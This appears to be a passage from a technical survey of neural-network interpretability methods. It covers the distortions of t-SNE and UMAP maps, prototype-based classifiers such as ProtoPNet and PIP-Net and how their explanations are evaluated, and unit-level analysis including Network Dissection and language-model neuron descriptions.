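Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this into a general result. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours, and ask for a layout in which neighbours are closer than r and all other pairs are at least αr apart. A smaller α allows more overlap between the two groups. For more than 82 inputs, they show that all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need a number of dimensions that is at least

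(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

The bound applies to any drawing method and any kind of space, given a suitably general definition of dimension, and it grows slowly with the number of inputs n. In ordinary Euclidean space, most graphs need many more dimensions, a number proportional to n, if the layout must completely separate neighbours from non-neighbours.

So no flat map can preserve the neighbourhoods in most graphs, but "most" counts every possible graph equally. Trained networks do not produce neighbourhoods at random, and some simple structures, such as a chain or a ring, fit easily on a page. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs in which inputs form clusters, and those still typically need more dimensions as n grows, even when the clusters are prominent. How much a particular map loses has to be measured, since the MNIST digits can look almost perfectly separate on a t-SNE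 map that has lost about two thirds of each image's nearest neighbours.

t-SNE maps can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the width of the rest of the data (or by 1, if that width is less than 1). They proved that on a finished t-SNE map with many points, this ratio can't be much more than 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the data. Each input has a guaranteed minimum total affinity, so attraction would pull its point back if it moved too far away. In practice the ratio was rarely above 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

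Language models produce outliers of this kind. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted the lengths of activation vectors in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa. In both models, the vector for the first position in a text was far longer than the others. Ning and colleagues warn that a few such vectors can hide the structure of all the rest in a PCA or UMAP plot. Measuring the lengths directly before plotting reveals the outliers and lets the researcher decide whether to rescale the vectors or leave some out.

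Bergam and colleagues compared the effects of adding hubs and outliers to activations from RoBERTa, another language model, for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 hub points could halve the map's silhouette score for the topics. Adding about 1,100 outliers did not degrade the clusters, but the map did not show that a third of its points were outliers.

### Repeated runs

A common precaution is to draw the map several times and trust only what stays the same. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tests this on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 UMAP runs for each. To compare two maps, the study lines them up as closely as possible and measures the distances between matching points.

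How much the map varied between runs differed greatly between datasets. On a small artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same settings could count different numbers of groups. With points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, the map barely changed over 1,000 runs, but it consistently showed dense and sparse patches that came from random noise in the sample.

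Stability across runs is therefore necessary for trusting a pattern, but it isn't enough. A fixed starting layout makes false patterns harder to notice, because it helps repeated runs agree even when a pattern isn't real. The study's remedy for the Gaussian is to vary the data as well as the random start. Adding 1% or 5% noise before each run, then taking each point's median position across the runs, reduced the false structure with little effect on the usual measures of map quality. More noise damaged the fine detail.

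### Checking a pattern in the original space

Critics have compared these maps to art and to reading tea leaves, and some want scientists to stop using them. De Bodt and colleagues, who include developers of t-SNE software and of UMAP, accept that the maps distort data and that people often misuse them, but defend them as a way of finding hypotheses. In their own work, they have used maps to find clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and incorrect labels, none of which requires accurate distances on the page. They write that a flat map should not be the basis for a definitive statement about the data.

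This seems right for network layers, where a hypothesis is usually easy to test. The researcher already has the full activation table and can often add rows by running more inputs. The argument against maps is stronger when a paper presents a map without testing the hypotheses it suggests, because even readers who know the map's faults find a striking image hard to disbelieve.

The simplest check measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours in the layer are still among its nearest neighbours on the map. De Bodt and colleagues use the ten nearest, and also measure the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. Calculating the share of neighbours kept separately for each cluster would show whether the map is less reliable in the region a claim depends on.

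The settings need checking too. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which uses UMAP on measurements other than activations, warns that setting the number of neighbours too low can produce misleading clusters. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried every neighbour setting from 3 to 12 for each layer of three language models and kept the map with the highest trustworthiness, a score that penalises false neighbours. It then compared the maps with human ratings of emotion and found a statistically significant match in 41 layers of Gemma, 34 of LLaMA and 10 of Mistral. Trustworthiness does not depend on the ratings, so selecting maps this way avoids choosing whichever setting best fits the hypothesis.

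If expected clusters fail to appear, the cause may be the data, the settings or the way the program placed the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) distinguishes these causes by examining the affinities before t-SNE or UMAP places any points. For each input, precision is the share of its total affinity that goes to inputs with the same label. Recall measures how many of the inputs with that label it has any link to. Raising the perplexity tends to add links between different labels, which lowers precision, while a very low perplexity can leave members of the same cluster unconnected. If both measures are high and the map still shows no clusters, the problem arose when the program placed the points.

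In the toy layer of dogs and cats, indoors and outdoors, "dog indoors" has 0.384 of its affinity with the other dog and 0.616 with the two cats. The first figure is its precision for "dog", which stays below 0.5 at any perplexity because "cat indoors" is just as close as "dog outdoors". The map is a square with no clump of dogs. Yet unit 1 alone distinguishes the dogs from the cats, so a map without clusters is weak evidence that a layer does not represent something.

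A classifier provides a better test. The researcher trains it on some rows of the activation table and measures how well it predicts the labels of the others. The held-out rows matter because a classifier can usually separate its training examples by chance when the layer has more units than there are examples. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), harmful and safe prompts separated clearly on t-SNE maps of every layer of a language model, and linear classifiers then distinguished the two with near-perfect accuracy, even from early layers. A stricter test would also hold out whole sources of prompts, since harmful and safe examples from different collections may differ in style as well as content.

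High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same study investigated this by deactivating neurons and measuring how the model's safety and reasoning changed.

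## Prototype autoencoders and what their explanations establish

People draw a t-SNE map after training a network, and the network's predictions do not depend on it. A prototype network, by contrast, classifies an image by measuring how far the image's activation vector lies from a few stored vectors, each of which people can view as a picture. Its explanations take the form "this is a 6 because it resembles this typical 6".

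Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such a network around an autoencoder. They contrast it with post-hoc explanation, where interpreting an already trained network can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations. They call their own explanations loyal to what the network computes, because the distances in the explanation are the ones the network uses to make its prediction. This is true of the last few steps, but the explanations don't cover the earlier steps that turn the image into an activation vector.

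### From an image to a prediction

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list. The space of these lists is the latent space, and each of its coordinates is a latent unit. The encoder's output is a layer like any other, so it has its own activation table.

Li and colleagues attach a classifier to this output. It stores m prototypes, p₁ to pₘ, which are points in the latent space. For an image with latent vector z, it first computes the squared Euclidean distance to each prototype:

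‖z − p₁‖², ‖z − p₂‖², …, ‖z − pₘ‖²

Each of these numbers is the output of one prototype unit. The classifier then combines them into a score for each class k, using a table of weights W:

vₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(k) = exp(vₖ) / Σₗ exp(vₗ)

A large distance means a poor match, so a prototype that is typical of a class normally has a negative weight for that class. The decoder lets people see the prototypes by turning points in the latent space into pictures, but it plays no part in the prediction.

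The toy layer of dogs and cats can serve as a latent space with two latent units. Suppose the network has one prototype at "dog indoors", which is (1, 0), and another at "cat indoors", which is (0, 0). Let W be minus the identity matrix, so that each prototype's distance counts against its own class with a weight of −1 and has no effect on the other class. The photograph "dog outdoors" has the latent vector (1, 1). Its squared distances to the two prototypes are 1 and 2, which makes the scores −1 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is

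e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.73

The explanation is that the photograph is closer to the typical dog than to the typical cat. With one prototype per class and these fixed weights, the network always chooses the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues usually let the network learn the weights instead, so every prototype can affect every class.

### The four terms of the loss

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder, the prototypes and the weights all at once to reduce a single quantity:

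L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error. It is the average of −ln p over the training images, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the toy example, "dog outdoors" contributes −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

R is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. Without this term, there would be no reason to trust the decoder's pictures of the prototypes.

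R₁ is the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes. Reducing it pulls the prototypes towards encoded training images. The decoder is continuous, so points very close together should decode to similar pictures, and a prototype next to an encoded 6 should decode to something that looks like a 6.

R₂ instead averages the squared distance from each training image to its nearest prototype. Reducing this average gathers the images around the prototypes and spreads the prototypes out, because every image has to be close to one.

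Both prototypes in the toy example coincide with photographs, so R₁ is zero. The two indoor photographs are at distance 0 from their nearest prototype and the two outdoor ones are at squared distance 1, so R₂ is 0.5. The encoder could reduce R₂ to zero without changing the predictions by setting the "outdoors" unit to 0 for every photograph. But then the decoder could no longer distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and R would rise. The trained latent space is a compromise among the four terms, and the λ values set their relative weights. Li and colleagues set all three λ values to 0.05 for their handwritten digits.

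They tested the two prototype terms, R₁ and R₂, on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the network had to classify each picture by which of 11 angles it showed. With all the terms included, the 11 prototypes decoded to recognisable cars. Without R₁, or without both R₁ and R₂, the decoded pictures no longer looked like real images. When only R₂ was removed, some of the prototypes resembled one another, and together they did not cover the full range of inputs. These results were judged by eye, but they are what one would expect from the formulas.

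### Handwritten digits

The main test used the MNIST digits. The encoder reduces the 784 pixels of each image to ten channels on a two-by-two grid, which gives 40 latent units. The classifier has 15 prototypes and learns its own weights.

The prototype network classified 99.22% of 10,000 test images correctly. Accuracy was 99.24% when Li and colleagues replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary one, and 99.23% when they also removed the decoder, which left a standard convolutional network. These differences amount to one or two images. On the cars, the prototype network reached 93.5% and the ordinary network 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. Using prototypes therefore barely reduced accuracy on these simple tasks.

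Training produced three prototypes that look like a 6, three that look like a 2, two that look like a 3, and one for each of the other seven digits. The three 6s have differently shaped loops. When Li and colleagues ran one test image of a 6 through the network, these three were its nearest prototypes, with one much closer than the other two. The network gave the class 6 a probability of 99.99%.

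The learned weights show how the network makes such a prediction. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, and the one that looks like a 1 has a weight of −24.16 for the class 1. An image of a 6 is far from both prototypes, so both classes lose most of their score. The class 6 loses little because the image is close to the prototype that looks like a 6. The network therefore chooses 6 largely by eliminating other classes, and the image's resemblance to a typical 6 is only part of the reason.

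For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the class that the picture resembles. The exception is one of the 2s:

| Prototype | Weight for class 1 | Weight for class 2 | Weight for class 7 | Weight for class 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "2" | −5.63 | −8.78 | −0.36 | 1.69 |
| Second "2" | 1.49 | −13.31 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Third "2" | −0.62 | −2.69 | −4.82 | −4.14 |

The farther an image is from the third "2" prototype, the lower its scores for 7, 8 and 2, but the scores for 7 and 8 fall more than the score for 2. Li and colleagues describe this prototype as shared by the three classes, because its picture would look like a 7 if the tail were removed and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined. This interpretation is reasonable, but they could give it only because they had the weights. Someone who saw only the picture would call the unit a detector of 2s, which describes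 what the prototype is near but misses most of the unit's effect on the output.

Li and colleagues also draw conclusions from what the prototypes leave out. Because all the car prototypes have the same average colour, they infer that colour was unimportant when the network classified a car's angle. The prototypes for a clothing dataset lack stripes and collars, which they take to mean that the outline matters more. Compression could also explain the missing details, since a small latent space may have no room for them even if they would help. Passing ordinary images through the autoencoder and checking whether their colours and stripes survive would help to separate the two explanations.

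### Prototype units and latent units

The digit network has 15 prototype units and 40 latent units, and its explanations give a meaning only to the prototype units. That meaning is set by design, so nobody has to discover it by experiment. Each prototype unit outputs the squared distance to one point, the decoder can draw that point, and the weight table lists the effect of the distance on each class.

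A latent unit has no such description. The design fixes its place, as one of ten channels at one of four positions, and training determines the rest. No term in the loss rewards a latent unit for representing anything in particular. The prototype terms and the class scores depend on the latent vectors only through their distances to the prototypes, and rotating all the vectors and prototypes together leaves those distances unchanged.

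A prototype's picture does not show what each latent unit contributes, because it is decoded from the values of all 40 units together. If the seventeenth unit has a high value for the prototype that looks like a 6, it might contribute to the loop, the slant, the thickness of the line, or a mixture of these that has no name. To find out, a researcher has to run a separate test, such as changing that unit alone and decoding the result.

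The toy network shows what the classifier does use. For any latent vector (a, b), the difference between the "dog" score and the "cat" score is

[a² + b²] − [(a − 1)² + b²] = 2a − 1

The second latent unit drops out, because both prototypes are indoors. The prediction depends on the first unit alone, so it would be fair to say that this network classifies with its "dog" unit. Now move the second prototype from "cat indoors" to "cat outdoors", at (0, 1). The difference becomes

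[a² + (b − 1)²] − [(a − 1)² + b²] = 2a − 2b

and the network now classifies along the direction (1, −1), which mixes the animal with the setting. "Dog outdoors" is equally close to both prototypes, so its probability of being a dog falls to 0.5. The latent units are the same as before and each prototype is still a good example of its class, yet the decision no longer corresponds to either unit. In general, with one prototype per class and the same fixed weights, the choice between two classes depends on the direction from one prototype to the other. Nothing in the design makes that direction line up with a latent unit.

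The word "prototype" has a different meaning in few-shot learning, where a system must learn a class from a handful of examples. There, a prototype is often the mean of the examples' activation vectors. The mean of the two toy dogs is (1, 0.5). No photograph lies there, and R₁ would penalise a prototype at that point because the nearest photograph is at squared distance 0.25. Li and colleagues stress that such a mean need not look like anything real, and that such a method allows only one prototype per class.

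People also speak loosely of the image that best represents a unit. They mean an image synthesised by activation maximisation, which searches for an input that makes the unit's activation as large as possible. These images tend to be unrecognisable unless the search also favours natural-looking ones, and Li and colleagues object that the result then reflects that preference as well as the network. Still, a synthesised image concerns a single unit, whereas a prototype in their sense concerns a location in the whole latent space.

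### From whole images to parts of images

A whole-image prototype works for centred digits, but two photos of the same bird species may differ in pose and background and look alike only at the beak. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, compares parts of images instead. Most later work on prototypes builds on it.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each position. In their own experiments the grid is seven by seven and each vector has 128 entries. A prototype is a single vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and the vector at every position, and converts it into a similarity:

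log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is very large when the match is exact, 0.69 when d² is 1, and close to zero when d² is large. The prototype's score for the image is its highest similarity at any position, and a final layer of weights adds up the scores for each class.

ProtoPNet has no decoder. Each class has its own prototypes, and training pulls them towards parts of images from that class while pushing parts of other images away. The program then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch in the training images of its class, so people can look at the patch. A last round of training adapts the final layer to the replacements.

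To draw the patch, the original program enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and marks the region with high values. Schlinge and colleagues point out that this assumes each vector describes only the part of the image beneath its position in the grid, although earlier layers may have moved information between positions. They instead trace the similarity back through the network to the pixels.

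ProtoPool, a successor to ProtoPNet, lets classes share prototypes, so it needs about 200 for 200 bird species, where ProtoPNet uses 2,000. It also scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity across the image, which favours features that appear in one place over features that appear everywhere.

PIP-Net treats each channel of the grid as a prototype instead of storing vectors. It applies softmax across the channels at every position, which pushes each patch to belong mainly to one channel. During training, it learns to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same channel. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a prototype in PIP-Net as one dimension of the latent space.

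PIP-Net is therefore an exception to the distinction between prototype units and latent units, since its prototype units are latent units. The softmax and the training method give each unit its own role but do not determine what that role is. PIP-Net stores no patches for its prototypes, so people interpret a prototype by collecting the image patches that activate it most. This is unit-level analysis and requires the same caution about which images were used.

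### When one explanation fits two predictions

ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest scores, often ten of them. The prediction, however, depends on all the scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show what can go wrong with an invented network that has five prototypes and tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

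| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding the products gives image A 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. Image B gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as emperor. The top prototype in both images is the royal beak, with a score of 8. An explanation that shows only the top prototype would be the same for the two images, and for image B it would support royal even though the network's output is emperor.

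Soria and colleagues propose adding prototypes to the explanation, highest score first, until it guarantees the prediction. After each addition, the program considers the worst case, in which every prototype not yet on the list takes whatever value would count most against the predicted class, up to the lowest score on the list. If the predicted class still wins, the explanation is sufficient.

For image A, the royal beak alone does not guarantee the answer "royal". The other prototypes could score anything from 0 to 8, and in the worst case emperor would win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, with its score of 3, limits the remaining three prototypes to at most 3. Royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two prototypes and their scores guarantee the answer. The neck patch is a feature of emperor penguins, but it helps explain the answer "royal" because its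 score is low.

Explanations of real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven datasets, and MNIST was the only one for which fewer than ten prototypes were enough on average. The average was 25 for a dataset of car models and 239 for CUB-200, the standard collection of 200 bird species. They conclude that nearly all the original ten-prototype explanations are misleading. The averages do not quite establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average a lot. On the car dataset, correct predictions needed 12 prototypes on average and incorrect ones needed 141, so many of the correct predictions may have needed ten or fewer.

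ProtoPNet does better on a milder test. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) deleted all but the top-ranked prototypes and checked whether the network's predictions changed. ProtoPNet's predictions usually stayed the same with relatively few prototypes. Only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions stayed the same with its top ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202.

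Keeping only the royal beak for image A leaves 80 for royal and 0 for emperor, so this explanation passes the test of Davoodi and colleagues even though it fails the stricter one. The milder test may be enough for someone who wants to know what mattered most in one image, but not for someone who wants to predict how the network will treat the next image with a royal beak.

Sufficient explanations avoid the problem of being misleading, but few people could read them. Soria and colleagues also tried explanations built from distances between particular patches and prototypes, using the fact that a patch's distance to one prototype limits its possible distances to the others. These explanations could contain thousands of distances, and for misclassified birds they included every possible pair of patch and prototype. Soria and colleagues concede that humans arguably cannot interpret explanations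 of this size, and they attribute the problem to the networks rather than the method.

The network's design makes a difference. In the 2026 comparison, Soria and colleagues measured how many top prototypes each network needed to guarantee a prediction on the same birds. The average was 314 for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for a variant called TesNet, and 18 for PIP-Net. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 82.5% to 86.8%, so those with shorter explanations did not predict much worse. The numbers varied widely from image to image, and ProtoPool's 67 is about 30% of its prototypes. PIP-Net benefits from a final layer in which most weights are zero and none are negative, so most prototypes have no effect on a given class.

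### Similar to the network and similar to a person

Even a sufficient list would be no use if people misunderstood the pictures on it. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how closely the pictures and the predictions depend on one another. They took ProtoPNet-type networks that recognise bird species, replaced the bird patches with the best-matching patches from photographs of cars, and trained the networks a little further. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate network and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest.

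The networks could now "explain" that a bird belonged to some species because part of it resembled part of a car. Some matches made some sense, such as black wings with black car doors, or orange feathers with orange paintwork. Others made less sense, such as a bird's belly with a headlight. The final layer receives only numbers, so a car patch can replace a bird patch if the encoder gives the two similar vectors.

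Baniecki and Biecek's experiment shows that a prototype network's high accuracy is no evidence that people will understand its pictures correctly. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", because they chose the car patches on purpose. An ordinary network takes its prototypes from the birds it trained on, and those pictures may well be more informative. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of visual confirmation bias, in which people tend to find a resemblance between two patches once an explanation has placed them side by side. For example, a match between two beaks looks convincing even if the network matched them for their colour.

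Davoodi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge six part-prototype methods on images of birds, cars, and a set of dogs, cats and related animals. In one task, the workers saw an important prototype next to the region of a new image that it matched, and decided whether the two showed the same concept. They saw two such pairs at a time and could choose either, both or neither. TesNet did best, with 43% of its pairs chosen, and ProtoPNet came second with 40%. Some workers may have picked only the better of two acceptable pairs, which would make these figures too low. Even so, they are far below what one would expect if people saw the same concept in the regions that the networks match.

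Another task seems to favour the methods. Workers saw the top ten prototypes for an image and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% of the time for ProtoPool. But the study included only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer, and it labelled each prototype with its class number. A worker could do well without looking at the pictures by picking the number that appeared most often near the top of the list. The result shows that people can follow how the scores are added up, which there was little reason to doubt. The 43% bears on the harder question of whether they understand the similarities that go into the sum.

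### Diversity constraints and better measurements

One response is to train the network to learn better prototypes. R₂ already spreads prototypes out in the original autoencoder, and several successors of ProtoPNet go further. TesNet requires the prototypes within a class to be at right angles. SPARROW penalises prototypes that point in similar directions and pulls each one closer to the image parts it should match. Both are meant to make each prototype represent a distinct concept.

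The workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study also judged whether individual prototypes marked a relevant part of the object and nothing else. They accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes, the highest share of any method, and 52% of SPARROW's, the lowest. ProtoPNet, which has no diversity constraint, was in between at 66%. Diversity alone therefore does not make prototypes understandable. TesNet also differs from ProtoPNet in other ways, including how it measures similarity, so the study cannot show which of the changes helped.

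Another response is to measure the quality of explanations as routinely as accuracy. Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 measures, 13 of them new. One adds noise outside the region an explanation highlights and checks whether the prototype's score changes. If it does, the region leaves out something that affects the score. Others change the brightness, blur or compression of the whole image, or calculate how much of the highlighted region falls on the background.

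Another measure is the number of prototypes active in an image, where a prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest. On the birds, ProtoPNet had 1,348 active prototypes out of 2,000 for an average image, while PIP-Net had 68. An explanation that shows ten of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore leaves out more than a thousand other active ones. But the ranking depends on the data. On a set of ten kinds of animal, ProtoPool had 3 active prototypes, ProtoPNet had 16, and PIP-Net had 71.

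Schlinge and colleagues also examined a step in ProtoPNet that removes prototypes that seem to represent the background. Accuracy on the birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that the network had been using those prototypes. This is weak evidence because the drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before, which is a stronger sign.

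PIP-Net did best on most of these measures. Schlinge and colleagues tuned each network's training separately, but they gave all the networks the same underlying image network and grid size, and they departed from the original studies' training procedures. Most measures of prototype quality used only the five most active prototypes in each image. None of the measures involve human judges, and a channel can respond to the same part of every bird and ignore changes in brightness without standing for anything a person would recognise. Davoodi and colleagues did not include PIP-Net among their six methods, so their study does not show whether people would recognise what PIP-Net's units respond to.

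## Unit-level analysis: finding what a single unit responds to and does

People interpret a PIP-Net prototype by collecting the image patches that activate it most. They can do the same for any unit in any network, including networks that weren't designed to be interpretable. Researchers also synthesise images that excite a unit, match its activations against labelled concepts, and use a language model to describe it. These methods mostly concern what the unit responds to. Researchers find out what it does by removing it and seeing how the network's output changes.

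### Most activating inputs and synthesised images

Sorting a unit's column of the activation table puts its most activating inputs at the top. A convolutional unit has a value at every position in an image, so people usually look at the patch around the highest value. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that responds to table lamps in a network trained only to name scenes.

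This takes little effort, but the top 15 images out of 50,000 cover only 0.03% of the column's entries, and the rest may follow a different pattern. The images also come from a limited dataset, so if every dog in it is brown, it is still hard to tell a unit for dogs from a unit for brown animals.

Activation maximisation does without a dataset. It starts from a random image and calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

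x ← x + η ∂aᵢ(x)/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and η sets the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient, but changes the weights instead of the image. Most versions keep the images recognisable by subtracting a penalty for unnatural ones, or by searching only among images that a second network can generate. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2016 method that uses the second approach.

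If the search for the toy layer's "dog" unit produced brown fur but no dog, that would be good evidence that the unit responds to brown animals. An image of a brown dog would not settle the question, because it would activate both a dog unit and a brown-animal unit. A synthesised image also shows only one way to excite the unit, and someone still has to decide what it depicts.

### Network Dissection

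Interpreting pictures by eye is slow when a layer has hundreds of units, and two people may describe the same picture differently. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to replace this judgement with a measurement of how well each unit's activations pick out the pixels that show each of 1,197 visual concepts.

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which combines five existing image collections. These concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped 29 overly general words such as "machine", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. Scene labels average 38 images each,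 while object-part labels average 854.

The program runs all the images through the network and records each unit's grid of activations. For unit k, it finds the threshold Tₖ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

On a 13 by 13 grid, this leaves an average of 0.85 active positions per image. Each unit has its own threshold, so the general size of its activations doesn't matter.

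The grid is much coarser than the image. The program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages, and marks every pixel where the enlarged value reaches Tₖ. The marked pixels are the unit's mask for image x, written Mₖ(x). The pixels that people have labelled with concept c form another mask, L_c(x). The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, of the two masks:

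IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The top line counts the pixels in both masks and the bottom line counts the pixels in at least one of them. Each sum runs over all the images that have labels of the same category as c. Here is a small count for one unit and the concept "dog":

| Photograph | Pixels in the unit's mask | Dog pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
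| First | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The IoU is 4/16 = 0.25. The score falls when the unit activates where there is no dog, as in the second photograph, and when it does not activate where there is one, as in the third.

Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low: if a unit's mask and a concept cover the same number of pixels, they need to share only about 8% of them. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

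The 0.5% threshold matters more, because it favours specific concepts over common ones. A colour that covers 20% of all pixels could score at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the unit's mask lay entirely within it. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both matched "brown" best, which is true of both units but doesn't distinguish them.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts among its detectors' labels. A layer with five dog detectors and one grass detector has two unique detectors. In AlexNet, the lower layers mostly had units for colours and textures, while units for objects and parts were more common near the top. A network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

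A unit's label applies to a particular trained network and can change with more training. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it to recognise scenes. Of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 139 kept their labels. One of the others went from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls.

### How people judged the labels

Network Dissection checked its labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In an earlier study, three people had looked at the top patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and written a short phrase describing the unit. Workers first judged whether these phrases were valid, and the test included only the units whose phrases passed. Workers then saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, next to either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the text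 described most of the regions, without knowing where it came from.

| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human phrase judged descriptive | Network Dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% for conv5 is encouraging for an automatic method, but it applies only to the three quarters of the layer's units that people could already describe. The rate also varies with the type of concept. For conv5 units that detect objects, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. For texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%.

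The workers saw only regions where the unit was highly active, so they couldn't tell whether a label was too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a made-up unit that is active on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
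|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the three active images would find "animal" as good a label as "pet". The second column has the opposite fault, since "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores there. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores used to judge labels. They started with the inputs that fitted a correct label, then either removed half of them or doubled the set by adding wrong ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including IoU and ordinary correlation. A check that uses only the top inputs never detected the added errors. These results support Network Dissection's use of IoU, but they also mean that its human check is weaker evidence for the labels than its percentages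 suggest.

### Descriptions written by language models

Unlike Network Dissection, which can only choose labels from its list, a language model can write whatever description seems to fit. The GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested came from a 2023 OpenAI project that described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 read five short excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description. Then, given only the description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the predictions are no help.

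About 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or more. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the descriptions failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority. Even the high scores were too high, because half the test excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of inputs that fitted a correct label, a correlation calculated on this kind of sample fell for only about 60% of units, compared with nearly all units when inputs were sampled evenly. They think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions that had scored well.

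*NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing units that respond to several things, still scores descriptions by correlation, but on held-out text. Correlation is a sound choice if the test inputs cover the whole range of activations.

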